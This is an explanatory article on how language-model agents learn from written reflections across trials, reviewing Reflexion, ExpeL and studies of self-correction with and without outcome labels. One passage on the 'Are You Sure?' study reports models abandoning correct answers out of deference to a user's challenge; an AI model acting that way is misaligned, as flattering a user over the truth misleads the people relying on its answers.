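# Learning from stored experience and self-reflection across agent trials

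## Agents, trials and written lessons: the basic terms

Learning from stored experience is a family of methods for improving an agent built on a language model without changing the model itself. The agent attempts a task, the model writes a short text about what went wrong, and the surrounding program adds that text to the model's input before the next attempt. Two early systems established this approach. *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) had an agent retry the task it had just failed, while *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) had an agent use its notes on tasks it had not met before.

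### Agents and trials

A large language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the network's weights, the numbers it uses to compute these probabilities. A program turns the model into an agent by running it in a loop. The model produces an action as text, then the program carries out the action in an environment, such as a website, a game or a database, and adds the result to the model's prompt.

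*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes this loop in a form that both Reflexion and ExpeL adopted. At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and picks an action aₜ according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), where the context cₜ is the history so far, (o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, …, oₜ). *ReAct* added thoughts, which are pieces of reasoning that the model writes. Thoughts don't change the environment, but they join the context and so influence later actions. The main experiments used PaLM-540B with frozen weights and one to six worked examples in the prompt.

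A trial is one complete attempt at a task. *VRL-Bench* (Bai, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a test harness for repeated attempts, counts a trial from the environment's reset until the agent succeeds, fails or runs out of allowed interactions. Its agents cannot return to a halfway point and try another branch. Every new trial starts from the beginning, and the agent must reread anything the reset changes.

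Suppose an agent in a text simulation of a house has to put a washed apple in the fridge. It opens some drawers, finds the apple and puts it in the fridge unwashed. The trajectory is the full record of that trial, including the observations, actions and written reasoning. A reflection is text the model then writes about this one failure, perhaps saying that it should take the apple to the sink before going to the fridge. A lesson is, more broadly, any text that a model writes about past trials to guide later ones. The experience memory stores lessons, trajectories or both, and the program draws on it to fill the prompt in later trials.

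The natural baseline is plain retry, in which the same agent starts a new trial without any text from earlier failures. The new trial can follow a different trajectory because the program usually samples tokens at random from the model's probabilities, and a different choice early on can change the later steps. Researchers usually report success within k trials, which is the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once in at most k attempts.

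### How text changes behaviour without training

All of this relies on in-context learning. Its best-known demonstration is by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, with GPT-3, a model of 175 billion weights. They put a description of a task in the prompt, sometimes with solved examples, and let the model continue the text without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, GPT-3 answered 64.3% correctly from an instruction alone, 68.0% with one example in the prompt and 71.2% with as many as would fit.

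The probability of the next token depends on all the text before it, so new text at the top of the prompt shifts the probabilities of everything that follows. It is less clear how the model makes good use of an example. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" but left open whether the model learns a new task on the spot or recognises a pattern from training. The difference could matter for an agent with a memory. If recognition is closer to the truth, a lesson helps mainly by calling up something the model could already do, and advice that requires a new skill may have little effect.

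A lesson is also harder for the model to use than a worked example. The model can imitate the behaviour in an example, but it has to apply a lesson's conclusion at the right moment, in a situation that may look different. ExpeL supplies both general insights and whole trajectories of earlier successes. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, Shinn and colleagues usually kept no more than one to three reflections.

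### The same task again, or a stream of different ones

In the same-task setting, the agent fails, the environment resets, and the agent tries the identical task again with its reflection in the prompt. The reflection can therefore be very specific. For example, "The apple is in the second drawer" helps the agent in the next trial in that kitchen, but it would be useless or misleading in a different kitchen.

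In the cross-task setting, a lesson has to help with a held-out task, meaning one that played no part in producing the lesson. Zhao and colleagues compare ExpeL to a student who works through practice problems several times and then sits the exam once, because ExpeL gathers all its experience before the test begins. *Dynamic Cheatsheet* and *ReasoningBank* have no separate practice period. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) classifies them as online, meaning that they update their memories while the agent works through a sequence of tasks.

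Such a sequence, with one memory kept throughout, is called a task stream. *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) defines it formally using K families of tasks, each with its own inputs and reward. At each position in the stream, a task arrives from one family or a mixture of them, and the agent attempts it, receives a reward and revises its memory before the next task. The objective is performance on all K families, averaged over every position in the stream. An agent that learns one family by overwriting what it knew about another therefore loses points at each later position until it relearns the old material. This problem doesn't arise when an agent retries a single task, because the memory can be discarded after the last trial.

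The boundary between the settings is somewhat blurred. Bai and colleagues ran experiments on MiniWoB, a collection of small web-page exercises, where each new trial uses a new instance of the same type of exercise, so the agent cannot simply copy a value from its last attempt. They also took the update procedures of *Dynamic Cheatsheet* and *ACE*, which were designed for use across tasks, and applied them only to failures within a single case. How a method writes lessons is thus a separate choice from the setting in which it is tested, and a result from one setting may not hold in the other. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (2026) therefore reports both recovery on the tasks that supplied the failures and performance on held-out tasks.

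### The test environments

Six environments recur in the literature.

- ALFWorld, from Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues (2020), in *ALFWorld*, is a text simulation of household chores such as heating, cleaning and moving objects; it has six types of task, and agents are commonly tested on the 134 tasks set in rooms that do not occur in the training set.
- WebShop, from Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, is a simulated online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written requests. The agent must buy something that fits the request, and it earns a reward between 0 and 1 according to how well the type, attributes, options and price match. Only a reward of exactly 1 counts as success.
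- HotpotQA is a set of about 113,000 questions whose answers require facts from two or more Wikipedia passages. In the agent version the model searches Wikipedia itself.
- HumanEval asks for the body of a short computer program, given a description in ordinary language.
- WebArena sets tasks for an agent to carry out on websites through a browser, and the usual score is the share of tasks completed.
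- τ²-Bench, from Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *τ²-Bench*, puts the agent in the role of a customer-service representative who must follow company policy while talking to a customer played by another language model. It has 115 retail tasks, 50 airline tasks and a standard set of 114 telecom tasks, and in the telecom tasks the customer can also act, for instance by switching off airplane mode on a simulated phone.

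### Where the verdict comes from

A model needs some signal that a failure occurred before it can write about it. Studies differ a good deal in what provides this signal, and the differences matter at least as much as the wording of the reflections.

| Source of the verdict | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome label (a ground-truth verdict) | Exact match with the reference answer in HotpotQA | Rejects a right answer in different words |
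| Environment message | "Nothing happens", ALFWorld's reply to an action that fails | Concerns one step and may not reveal what was wrong with the plan |
| Hand-written rule | Shinn and colleagues end an ALFWorld trial after more than 30 actions, or when the same action keeps drawing the same reply | Treats a slow but sound attempt as a failure |
| Tests that the model wrote | Up to six unit tests per program in Reflexion's coding experiments | A bad test fails correct code, and a weak set of tests passes wrong code |
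| A model acting as judge | A separate prompt asks a language model whether the trajectory succeeded | The judge may share the agent's blind spots |
| The model's own opinion only | The model rereads its answer and decides whether to revise it | No new information enters |

Even the outcome label can be wrong. Yao and colleagues examined a sample of ReAct's failures on HotpotQA by hand and attributed 29% of them to correct answers that did not exactly match the reference answer. An agent that reflects on a trial wrongly marked as a failure will look for a mistake it did not make.

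External feedback is information about an attempt that comes from outside the model, such as labels, environment messages and hand-written rules. Self-written tests are only partly external. The computer runs the code, so a crash is external information, but the expected results come from the same model that wrote the program. A judge is harder to classify. If it is the agent's own model, given the same text and no further evidence, its verdict is close to the last row of the table. Revision without any external feedback is called intrinsic self-correction.

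A verdict gives the model something to write about and determines whether there will be another trial. If the program stops at the first attempt that matches the outcome label, the agent cannot replace a correct answer with a wrong one in a later trial. The label provides this protection however good or bad the reflections are, and a user who does not already know the answer cannot supply that label.

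### Reinforcement by words

Shinn and colleagues call their approach verbal reinforcement. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy is in the model's weights. The agent makes many attempts, a reward function gives each one a number, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more probable. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for language models, uses relative rewards among a set of sampled attempts, as *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) describes. If every attempt in a set earns zero, the set provides no signal because there are no differences to compare. A model can still write something about those failures, which is part of the appeal of verbal reinforcement.

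In verbal reinforcement, the policy is the frozen model, whose weights never change, together with its memory. The reward is the verdict, often just success or failure, which the model expands into a paragraph of explanation. The update is an edit to the memory. Chen and colleagues write the update as cₜ₊₁ = f(cₜ, Hₜ). Here c is the harness, meaning everything around the model (prompt, memory, tools, control code), H is the experience so far, and f is whatever procedure turns experience into a new harness.

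Storing lessons as text instead of updating the model's weights has practical advantages. Retraining a large model after every session would be prohibitively expensive, as Chen and colleagues point out, and training on a handful of recent interactions tends to damage its general abilities. Another reason, which influenced Zhao and colleagues, is that many of the strongest models are closed, so outsiders can send them text but cannot change their weights. People can also read the stored lessons, unlike a weight update.

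Unlike a gradient step, a written lesson comes with no assurance that it moves the agent in the right direction. Shinn and colleagues speak of a "semantic" gradient signal, but the analogy is loose on this point. A true gradient is the derivative of expected reward with respect to the weights, and a small enough step along it raises expected reward. (In practice the algorithm estimates the gradient from noisy samples and may settle on a mediocre policy, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good one either.) A written lesson isn't computed from a derivative. The model has to guess from a single verdict which of perhaps thirty actions was to blame, and it may guess wrong. It may also write a sound lesson and then fail to follow it. Bai and colleagues add that a failed trajectory has more than one possible repair, so a reflection can tie the agent to one account of the failure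 when a fresh attempt would have found a different route. Shinn and colleagues list the lack of a formal guarantee of success among the method's disadvantages.

Whether written lessons help is therefore an empirical matter, with two questions to answer. The first is whether a lesson achieves anything that another attempt would not. An agent with a 30% chance of success on each independent trial will solve a task within six trials about 88% of the time (1 − 0.7⁶) without learning anything, so a success rate that rises from trial to trial must be compared with the rate for plain retry before it can count as evidence of learning. The second is what self-critique adds when no information from outside the model shows whether the answer was right. A model that could not find the correct answer may also be unable to tell that the one it gave is wrong.

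## Reflexion: how an agent turns a failed trial into a lesson and retries

Both questions date back to the original Reflexion paper (Shinn et al., 2023), which compared the method with plain retry on some benchmarks and had the agent test its own work in the programming experiments. The experiments share one algorithm but differ in how a failed trial is detected, which accounts for much of the variation in the results.

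### The algorithm

Reflexion has three components. The actor attempts the task, the evaluator decides whether the attempt succeeded, and the self-reflection model writes the lesson. One language model can serve as both actor and self-reflection model, with a different prompt for each. The evaluator can be a model or a few lines of code.

```
memory ← empty list
repeat until the trial limit:
    reset the task to its starting state
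    trajectory ← actor(task, memory)
    verdict ← evaluator(trajectory)
    if verdict = success: stop
    reflection ← self-reflection model(trajectory, verdict, memory)
    add reflection to memory
    if memory is over its limit: delete the oldest reflection
```

For household tasks and question answering, the actor is a ReAct agent whose prompt includes a few successful trajectories as examples. Shinn and colleagues note that any other method of choosing actions would also work.

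After every step in ALFWorld, the evaluator applies its hand-written limits on repeated actions and trial length. The program also checks with the game engine each time whether the agent has reached the goal, so every recorded success is real. Shinn and colleagues discarded any richer score and passed on only success or failure, so that the method would also suit tasks where a finer reward is hard to design.

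The self-reflection model then receives the last state, the verdict, the whole trajectory and the lessons already in memory. It is prompted to think about the strategy instead of summarising the environment, and to write a short new plan naming the specific actions it should have taken. The prompt contains two worked examples, each a failed trajectory followed by a sample reflection. It does not include the correct solution.

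Reflexion kept at most three reflections for household tasks and question answering, and one for programming. When the limit is three, a fourth failure removes the first reflection, along with any facts the model hasn't copied into a newer one. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a Reflexion agent for controlling household devices that still uses this design. It pairs a ReAct actor with a queue of at most three reflections and removes the oldest first.

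### The mug and the desk lamp

In one ALFWorld task that Shinn and colleagues print in full, the agent must examine a mug with a desk lamp. The agent is in a bedroom with two desks, six drawers, six shelves and a few other places to search.

In the first trial the agent plans to find a mug, take it, and then find and use a lamp. It searches some drawers and then desk 1, where the environment lists a mug and a desk lamp among other objects. The agent picks up the mug. It could switch on the lamp beside it and finish the task, but it starts a new search for a lamp instead, beginning with desk 1. It is already there, so the environment returns "Nothing happens". The agent moves on to desk 2, which holds an alarm clock, a bowl, another mug and two pencils, and writes that it has found the lamp. It tries twice to use a lamp that isn't there, and the repetition rule ends the trial.

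The reflection on this failure includes a diagnosis, that the agent should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and a fact, that the lamp is on desk 1.

The second trial takes three actions. The agent goes straight to desk 1, takes the mug and turns on the lamp. Its written plan is still to find a mug and then a lamp, and it acts in that order. Of the two parts of the lesson, only the location changed what the agent did. Shinn and colleagues say the agent follows a more accurate plan in this trial, finding the mug after obtaining the lamp, but the trajectory they print doesn't match that description.

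The self-reflection model probably copied this diagnosis from its prompt. One of the two worked examples there involves a bowl and a desk lamp in a room with the same list of furniture, and the sample reflection reaches the same conclusion in nearly the same words. The diagnosis fits neither trial. In the example, the agent did find the lamp first. It switched the lamp on, walked to the other desk and picked up the bowl, but never brought the bowl back to the lamp.

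The lesson was still useful. The agent with reflections solved this task in two trials, while an agent without them needed six. ALFWorld returns objects to the same places after a reset, so a note of where an object is can save a long search even when the reasoning around it is wrong.

### Household tasks and online shopping

On the full set of 134 ALFWorld tasks, a ReAct agent built on GPT-3 solved 63% in its first trial. With reflections, it had solved 130 tasks, or 97%, after 12 trials. A comparison agent that retried without reflections reached 75%. It ran the same loop with its memory switched off, an option in Shinn and colleagues' published code. On these figures, retrying alone added 12 points to the first-trial score, and reflections added another 22.

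It is not entirely clear how long the baseline had to improve. An early version of the paper describes ending a run once a trial solved no new tasks. An agent with 34 tasks left and a 2% chance of solving each would solve none of them in about half of its trials (0.98³⁴ ≈ 0.50), so one trial without a new solution is weak evidence that the agent has reached its limit. Stopping too early could explain some of the 22-point gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. Later studies have also compared Reflexion with plain retry.

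Shinn and colleagues sorted the failures into two kinds. In what they call hallucination, the agent repeats an action that has just achieved nothing, as in the mug example. In inefficient planning, it uses up its 30 actions without finishing. With plain retry, hallucination failures outnumbered inefficient planning failures by roughly three to one from the first trial to the last. With reflections, inefficient planning failures disappeared, and the four tasks still unsolved all failed through hallucination. This fits the idea that much of the benefit came from remembering the room, since an agent that knows where things are is less likely to run out of actions. Shinn and colleagues also observe that reflections sometimes redirected the agent and sometimes summarized what it had already found.

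The ALFWorld result thus depends on the game engine accurately signaling when the agent had succeeded, and on the room staying the same from one trial to the next.

Reflexion produced no such gain on WebShop, the simulated online shop. Shinn and colleagues ran 100 shopping requests and stopped after four trials, when the success rate had risen from 33% to 35% with reflections and from 33% to 34% without them, a difference of one request. They reported that the agent wasn't writing helpful reflections. In the early version of the paper, they attributed the failure to the shop's search engine, whose results mattered more than the agent's plan. In the later version, they concluded that Reflexion struggles with tasks that require varied exploration.

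The contrast with ALFWorld makes sense, because an agent that fails a trial in the bedroom still learns where the lamp is. After a failed search in a shop, the agent knows that one set of words didn't work but has learned little about which words would.

### Questions with a known answer

For HotpotQA, Shinn and colleagues used samples of 100 questions. After each trial, they compared the agent's answer with the reference answer, and the agent stopped retrying the question if the two matched exactly. They had also tried a looser comparison of meaning, but it accepted wrong answers and rejected right ones often enough that a person would have had to check the grades.

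In the early version of the paper, a ReAct agent searching Wikipedia answered 34% of the questions correctly in its first trial. It retried the ones it got wrong, for seven trials in all, but solved no additional questions. The agent with reflections started at 32% and reached 54% (the abstract of the same version gives 51%).

The baseline gained nothing from six further attempts, which suggests it was hardly varying its behaviour. In the case that Shinn and colleagues describe, it repeated the same two searches and got the same results. Almost any new text in the prompt might have made it try something else, so the 20-point gap can't show that the content of the reflections mattered.

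A second experiment comes closer to isolating the effect of the reflection's content. The agent had the relevant Wikipedia passages in its prompt and only had to reason to the answer. It still got 39 of 100 questions wrong, and Reflexion raised its accuracy by 14 points. The published code offers four settings for what the agent sees on a retry: nothing, its last trajectory, its reflection, or both. Shinn and colleagues found that an agent given both its last trajectory and a reflection on it scored 8 points higher than one given only the trajectory.

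This is the most informative comparison in the paper because the reflection was the only difference between the two agents. Both knew they had failed and could see what they had written. But the eight-point gap is only eight questions out of 100, and a different sample could have given a noticeably different number.

Some of the reflections printed in the appendix are no better than the one about the lamp. For one question, the agent had to identify an actor who starred in the film *Grown-Ups* and name his best-known role in the British comedy *'Allo 'Allo!*. The agent looked up Gorden Kaye, the comedy's lead, who wasn't in the film, and answered with his role. In the next trial it looked up Sam Kelly, who was in both, and answered correctly. The reflection printed with these trials recommends searching for Gorden Kaye. If the model wrote it after the failure, as the algorithm prescribes,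 the agent succeeded by not following that recommendation.

In other cases, learning that the first answer was wrong was enough to reveal the right one. For example, the agent had to say which of two musicians, Jonny Craig or Pete Doherty, had been a member of more bands. It answered Doherty and was told this was incorrect, which left only Craig. On the retry it credited each man with seven bands but still concluded that Craig had been in more. That conclusion doesn't follow from the count, but it matched the reference answer.

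Few HotpotQA questions are that simple, and a verdict can also help more legitimately. Asked for a series of battles in the American Revolutionary War, the agent first named a single battle. After the verdict, it read the question more carefully and named the campaign. But it would not have known to look again if the program hadn't held the right answer. This objection applies to any self-correction study that relies on outcome labels.

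### Programs checked by the agent's own tests

Programming was the only area where Shinn and colleagues designed the loop to run without telling the agent whether its answer was actually correct. GPT-4 wrote a program and a set of unit tests, each with an input and the output GPT-4 expected. The computer discarded tests that weren't valid code and ran the program on the rest. If the program passed, the agent submitted it. Otherwise, the agent reflected on the failure and revised the program. The benchmark's own tests, which the agent didn't see, scored the final submission.

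Two of the benchmarks, HumanEval and MBPP, consist of short exercises originally written for Python. Shinn and colleagues also used versions in Rust, which has a much stricter compiler, and 40 hard puzzles from the practice site LeetCode.

| Benchmark | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with Reflexion |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, Python | 80.1% | 91.0% |
| HumanEval, Rust (50 hard problems) | 60.0% | 68.0% |
| MBPP, Python | 80.1% | 77.1% |
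| MBPP, Rust | 70.9% | 75.4% |
| LeetCode Hard, Python (40 problems) | 7.5% | 15.0% |

Reflexion's 91% on HumanEval became the paper's best-known result. Its LeetCode score doubled, but only from three solved problems to six. On MBPP in Python, Reflexion did worse than GPT-4 alone.

Shinn and colleagues traced that loss to the tests the agent wrote for itself. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) formally describes two ways such tests can mislead. Suppose a test has input x and expected output y, and let f be a correct program and g the faulty one being tested. If f(x) = g(x), the input doesn't expose the bug, and if every test is like this, the faulty program passes. If y ≠ f(x), the expected output is wrong, and even a correct program fails.

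A false pass ends the loop because the agent submits a wrong program as finished. On MBPP in Python, 16.3% of the programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues considered false failures less serious, since the agent can still recognize that the test is wrong and leave its program unchanged. But false failures were common. Among programs that failed the agent's tests, 40% on HumanEval and 59% on MBPP were correct.

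False passes alone can't explain a score below the baseline. When a wrong program passes, the agent misses a chance to fix it, but the program would have been wrong without Reflexion too. The score can fall below the baseline only if the agent turns correct programs into wrong ones or starts from worse programs than the baseline did. False failures can lead to the first problem because they prompt the agent to revise correct programs.

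A rough calculation shows how the two errors combine. GPT-4 alone solved about 80% of each benchmark. If the published error rates hold for its first programs, 100 of them would divide as follows.

| First program | HumanEval, Python | MBPP, Python |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong and fails the agent's tests: repair can help | 19 | 6 |
| Wrong but passes: the loop ends | 1 | 14 |
| Correct but fails: repair can do harm | 13 | 9 |
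| Correct and passes | 67 | 71 |

Each benchmark starts with 20 wrong programs. On HumanEval, 19 of them fail the tests and go back for repair. On MBPP only 6 do, along with 9 correct programs. These starting points make both the 11-point gain on HumanEval and the 3-point loss on MBPP plausible. MBPP in Rust, where Reflexion gained 4.5 points, also fits the pattern. About 16% of the passing programs were wrong there too, but GPT-4's first attempts were weaker, and by the same calculation about 19 in 100 were wrong and failed their tests.

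Later models have the same difficulty. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) had four models write ten tests per problem and repair their programs in up to two rounds. Their loop has no separate reflection step, but, as in Reflexion, the model's own tests determine whether a program passes. When the models saw the details of a failed self-written test, all four ended below their starting scores on HumanEval. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 94.5% to 87.2% and GPT-4o from 92.1% to 91.5%. When the benchmark's own tests replaced the self-written ones, all four models improved, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reaching 97.6% and GPT-4o 95.1%.

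The models correctly predicted 85% to 90% of individual test outputs on HumanEval. But one wrong prediction is enough to make a correct program fail, and only 44% to 59% of the problems had a test set with no errors. Based on the counts that Chen and colleagues report, about 77% of the GPT-4o programs that failed the model's own tests on HumanEval were correct. The figure was about 38% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of harder competition problems.

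A model that programs better therefore has less reason to trust a failed test that it wrote itself, unless its tests improve too. If nearly all of its programs are correct, most failures will come from errors in the tests. On the competition problems, GPT-4o improved from 46.0% to 49.1% when it learned only that a test had failed. None of the other three models gained overall.

Chen and colleagues also tried withholding the expected outputs. They gave the model the values its program computed at each stage and had it judge whether they made sense. This avoids false verdicts. GPT-4o's score on HumanEval rose from 92.1% to 93.3%. The gains were generally small, and some scores still fell.

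Reflexion reportedly checked programs against the hidden benchmark tests before repairing them. If so, part of its 11-point gain on HumanEval came from outcome labels, because they kept it from breaking programs that were already correct. The MBPP result is evidence against this report. Reflexion scored below GPT-4 there, which could happen with such a check only if its first programs were already worse than GPT-4's.

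The method also needs a capable model. Shinn and colleagues tested starchat-beta, a much weaker open model, and it scored 26% on HumanEval both with and without Reflexion, averaged over eight runs. They concluded that models become able to describe the faults in their own work as they get larger and stronger.

### Tests without reflections, and reflections without tests

The programming agent adds two steps to GPT-4, running tests and writing reflections. To separate their effects, Shinn and colleagues removed one step at a time on the 50 hard Rust problems.

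| Self-written tests | Reflections | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

When the agent had tests but wrote no reflections, it saw compiler errors and failed tests and tried to fix the program directly. It did no better than GPT-4's first attempt. Shinn and colleagues concluded that the fixes didn't use the information in the errors, and that on hard programs the agent needs to put the problem into words before it can use a test result.

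With reflections but no tests, the agent did worse than if it had stopped after its first program. It could not tell when a program was finished, so it went through every round of revision and broke some programs that had been correct.

Even when there is a real bug to fix, models often break something else. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) gives models programs with known bugs and compares each edit with the repair that was needed. In 39.2% of the repairs that failed their unit tests, the model had fixed all the original bugs but introduced a new one elsewhere. An agent that keeps revising a correct program runs this risk in every round, even though it has no bug to fix.

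The Rust table covers only 50 problems, so 52%, 60% and 68% correspond to 26, 30 and 34 solutions. Each effect is a difference of four problems, and its size could well change if the experiment were repeated. The direction of each effect is easier to believe because the explanation doesn't depend on Rust. A model that must repeatedly criticise its program, with no evidence about whether the program works, will eventually find fault with a correct one.

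## What self-critique adds without external feedback

Reflexion's programming agent did worse on the hard Rust problems when it wrote reflections without running tests than GPT-4 did with a single attempt. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) called such revision without external feedback "intrinsic self-correction" and asked why, if a model can produce the right answer on review, it didn't give that answer in the first place.

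Self-critique may help without external feedback because reviewing an answer is a different task from producing one, and sometimes an easier one. The model may have to detect that the answer is wrong, locate the error and repair it, three steps that Li (2026) tested separately in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. In a ten-line calculation, for example, it might notice that the total is too large, trace this to a multiplication in line four and redo the work from there. A model can also skip the first two steps and solve the whole problem again, which sometimes corrects a wrong answer and sometimes replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

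### The break-even condition

Because revision can spoil correct answers, fixing some errors isn't enough to raise accuracy. Suppose a model answers a share p of questions correctly. On review it corrects a share c of its wrong answers (the repair rate) and spoils a share h of its right ones (the damage rate). Its new accuracy is p(1 − h) + c(1 − p), and subtracting p gives the change:

Δ = c(1 − p) − hp

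Accuracy rises only if c(1 − p) exceeds hp, or equivalently, if c/h exceeds p/(1 − p). At p = 0.8, the model has four right answers for every wrong one, so c must exceed 4h. At p = 0.9, c must exceed 9h. If the model repairs 30% of its wrong answers, it breaks even when it spoils 7.5% of its right answers at p = 0.8, and only 3.3% at p = 0.9.

*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) states the same identity and reports two cases that illustrate it. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers and changed 19.1% of its right answers to wrong ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but changed only 5.4% of its right ones. The smaller model's accuracy still rose by 25.5 points, from 17.4%, while the larger model's fell by 1.1 points, because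 it started at 89.3% and had few wrong answers to correct.

The condition also explains an early result that looks paradoxical. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten models answer classification questions, then challenged each answer with "Are you sure?" or a variant of it. Every model changed a larger share of its wrong answers than of its right ones, so the models had some ability to distinguish them, but every model still lost accuracy, by 17 points on average. GPT-4 changed 30.3% of its wrong answers and 10.4% of its right ones, a ratio of about three. Because it started at about 88% accuracy, the ratio would have had to exceed seven for accuracy to rise, even if every changed wrong answer became right. Some of the changes were probably deference to the user rather than the result of review. The average loss was 22.9 points when the challenge began with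 "I don't think so", compared with 8.1 for the plain question.

### Accuracy with and without outcome labels

An outcome label protects right answers from revision, so h is zero and the change is c(1 − p), which can't be negative.

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the reported benefit of self-correction depended on this protection. They used three benchmarks where earlier work had reported improvements: GSM8K, CommonSenseQA (multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge) and the 100 HotpotQA questions from the Reflexion experiments, this time without access to Wikipedia. Each model answered, wrote a review and answered again with the review in its prompt, for at most two rounds. In one condition, the program used the label to stop as soon as the answer was right. In the other, the model chose whether to keep its answer without the label.

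| Model and benchmark | First answer | After revision, with labels | After two rounds, without labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0% | 29.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 59.0% | 43.0% |

All six scores rose with labels and fell without them. Some of the losses were tiny. GPT-4 was tested on samples of 200 questions (100 for HotpotQA), so its loss on CommonSenseQA was only four questions. Its loss on GSM8K was 13 questions, and GPT-3.5's drop on CommonSenseQA, where it was tested on 1,221 questions, was far too large to be chance.

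On CommonSenseQA, too, a model that uses labels to learn when its answer is wrong can improve with little skill. Each question has five options, so a model that picks at random among those it hasn't tried would correct half of its errors over two rounds. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9% and bring GPT-4 to 91%. With labels, GPT-3.5 actually reached 89.7% and GPT-4 reached 85.5%.

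Huang and colleagues therefore treat the results with labels as oracle performance, since anyone who already has the right answers has little reason to ask a model. The objection doesn't apply when a game engine or a test suite can report success without anyone having solved the task beforehand. An agent may fairly rely on such a signal if it will also be available in actual use. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) instead uses an oracle as an upper bound on improvement in small language models, including reasoning models, since a model that can't improve with the oracle's help won't improve without it.

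The wording of the review prompt could have caused some of the damage. On GSM8K, the prompt instructed GPT-3.5 to find problems with its answer, which assumes there are some. In one example, the model correctly calculated that a man who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. After the review prompt, it wrongly identified a mistake and abandoned the correct answer. Huang and colleagues also tested more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. When asked only to verify its answer and explain, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a percentage point, or one question in 200, on each of two benchmarks after two rounds. Llama-2 fell from 62.0% to 41.5% on GSM8K with the same wording. Careful wording limited the damage for GPT-4-Turbo, but no wording improved either model's accuracy.

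Each round of review also takes two more calls to the model, which the program could use to generate fresh answers instead. In self-consistency, or majority voting, the model answers the same question several times and the program picks the most common answer. Huang and colleagues compared voting with multi-agent debate, in which three copies of GPT-3.5 criticise one another's answers. A single answer scored 76.7% on GSM8K. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and voting 88.2%.

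A single model reviewing itself compares even less well with voting than a debate among copies does. In the main experiment, self-review lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 75.1%, using three calls. Voting over three answers from a slightly older version of the model scored 82.5%.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models could not properly judge whether their own reasoning was correct. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested this more directly in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They had Google's model PaLM 2 write step-by-step solutions to five kinds of puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of objects that people swap. For four of the five, human annotators with no special expertise marked the first mistaken step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked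 most of the solutions to the fifth. Five language models then had to name the mistaken step or report that there was none. GPT-4 did best, getting 52.9% right.

Checking each step separately didn't always help, because models then raised more false alarms about flawless solutions. If each check has an independent 5% chance of wrongly reporting an error, ten checks will raise at least one false alarm in about 40% of flawless solutions (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

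To test repair separately from error detection, Tyen and colleagues supplied the true location of the error. The program kept every step before the mistake, had PaLM 2 write a different version of the faulty step and let it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18% to 44% of the wrong answers. Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected 5% to 22%. Knowing the location helped, though part of the gain came from trying again.

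The true location of an error helps the program a lot because it also shows that there is an error. The program leaves solutions without errors unchanged, which gives much of the protection of an outcome label. Some right answers still turned wrong, since a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step. On the object-swapping puzzles, the repair rate was 43.9% and the damage rate was 6.7%. Tyen and colleagues calculate that these rates would raise an initial accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower one of 99% to 92.8%. The break-even point is an initial accuracy of about 87%.

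Li took up the same separation in 2026, using 500 of the harder GSM8K problems and three models.

| | DeepSeek-Chat | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial accuracy | 94.0% | 66.4% | 70.4% |
| Wrong solutions | 30 | 168 | 148 |
| Recognised as wrong | 56.7% | 81.5% | 10.1% |
| Repaired | 16.7% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Repaired, given the model's own guess at the location | 26.7% | 15.5% | 12.8% |

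DeepSeek-Chat, the strongest model, repaired the smallest share of its errors, 5 out of 30. Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make more arithmetic slips. The evidence for this is thin, because the 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek-Chat's repair rate runs from 6% to 35%, which covers most of the range for the other two models, and because the models classified their own errors. Still, the pattern wouldn't be surprising if it held up, since a problem that a model with 94% accuracy gets wrong is probably hard, and it is just as hard on a second reading.

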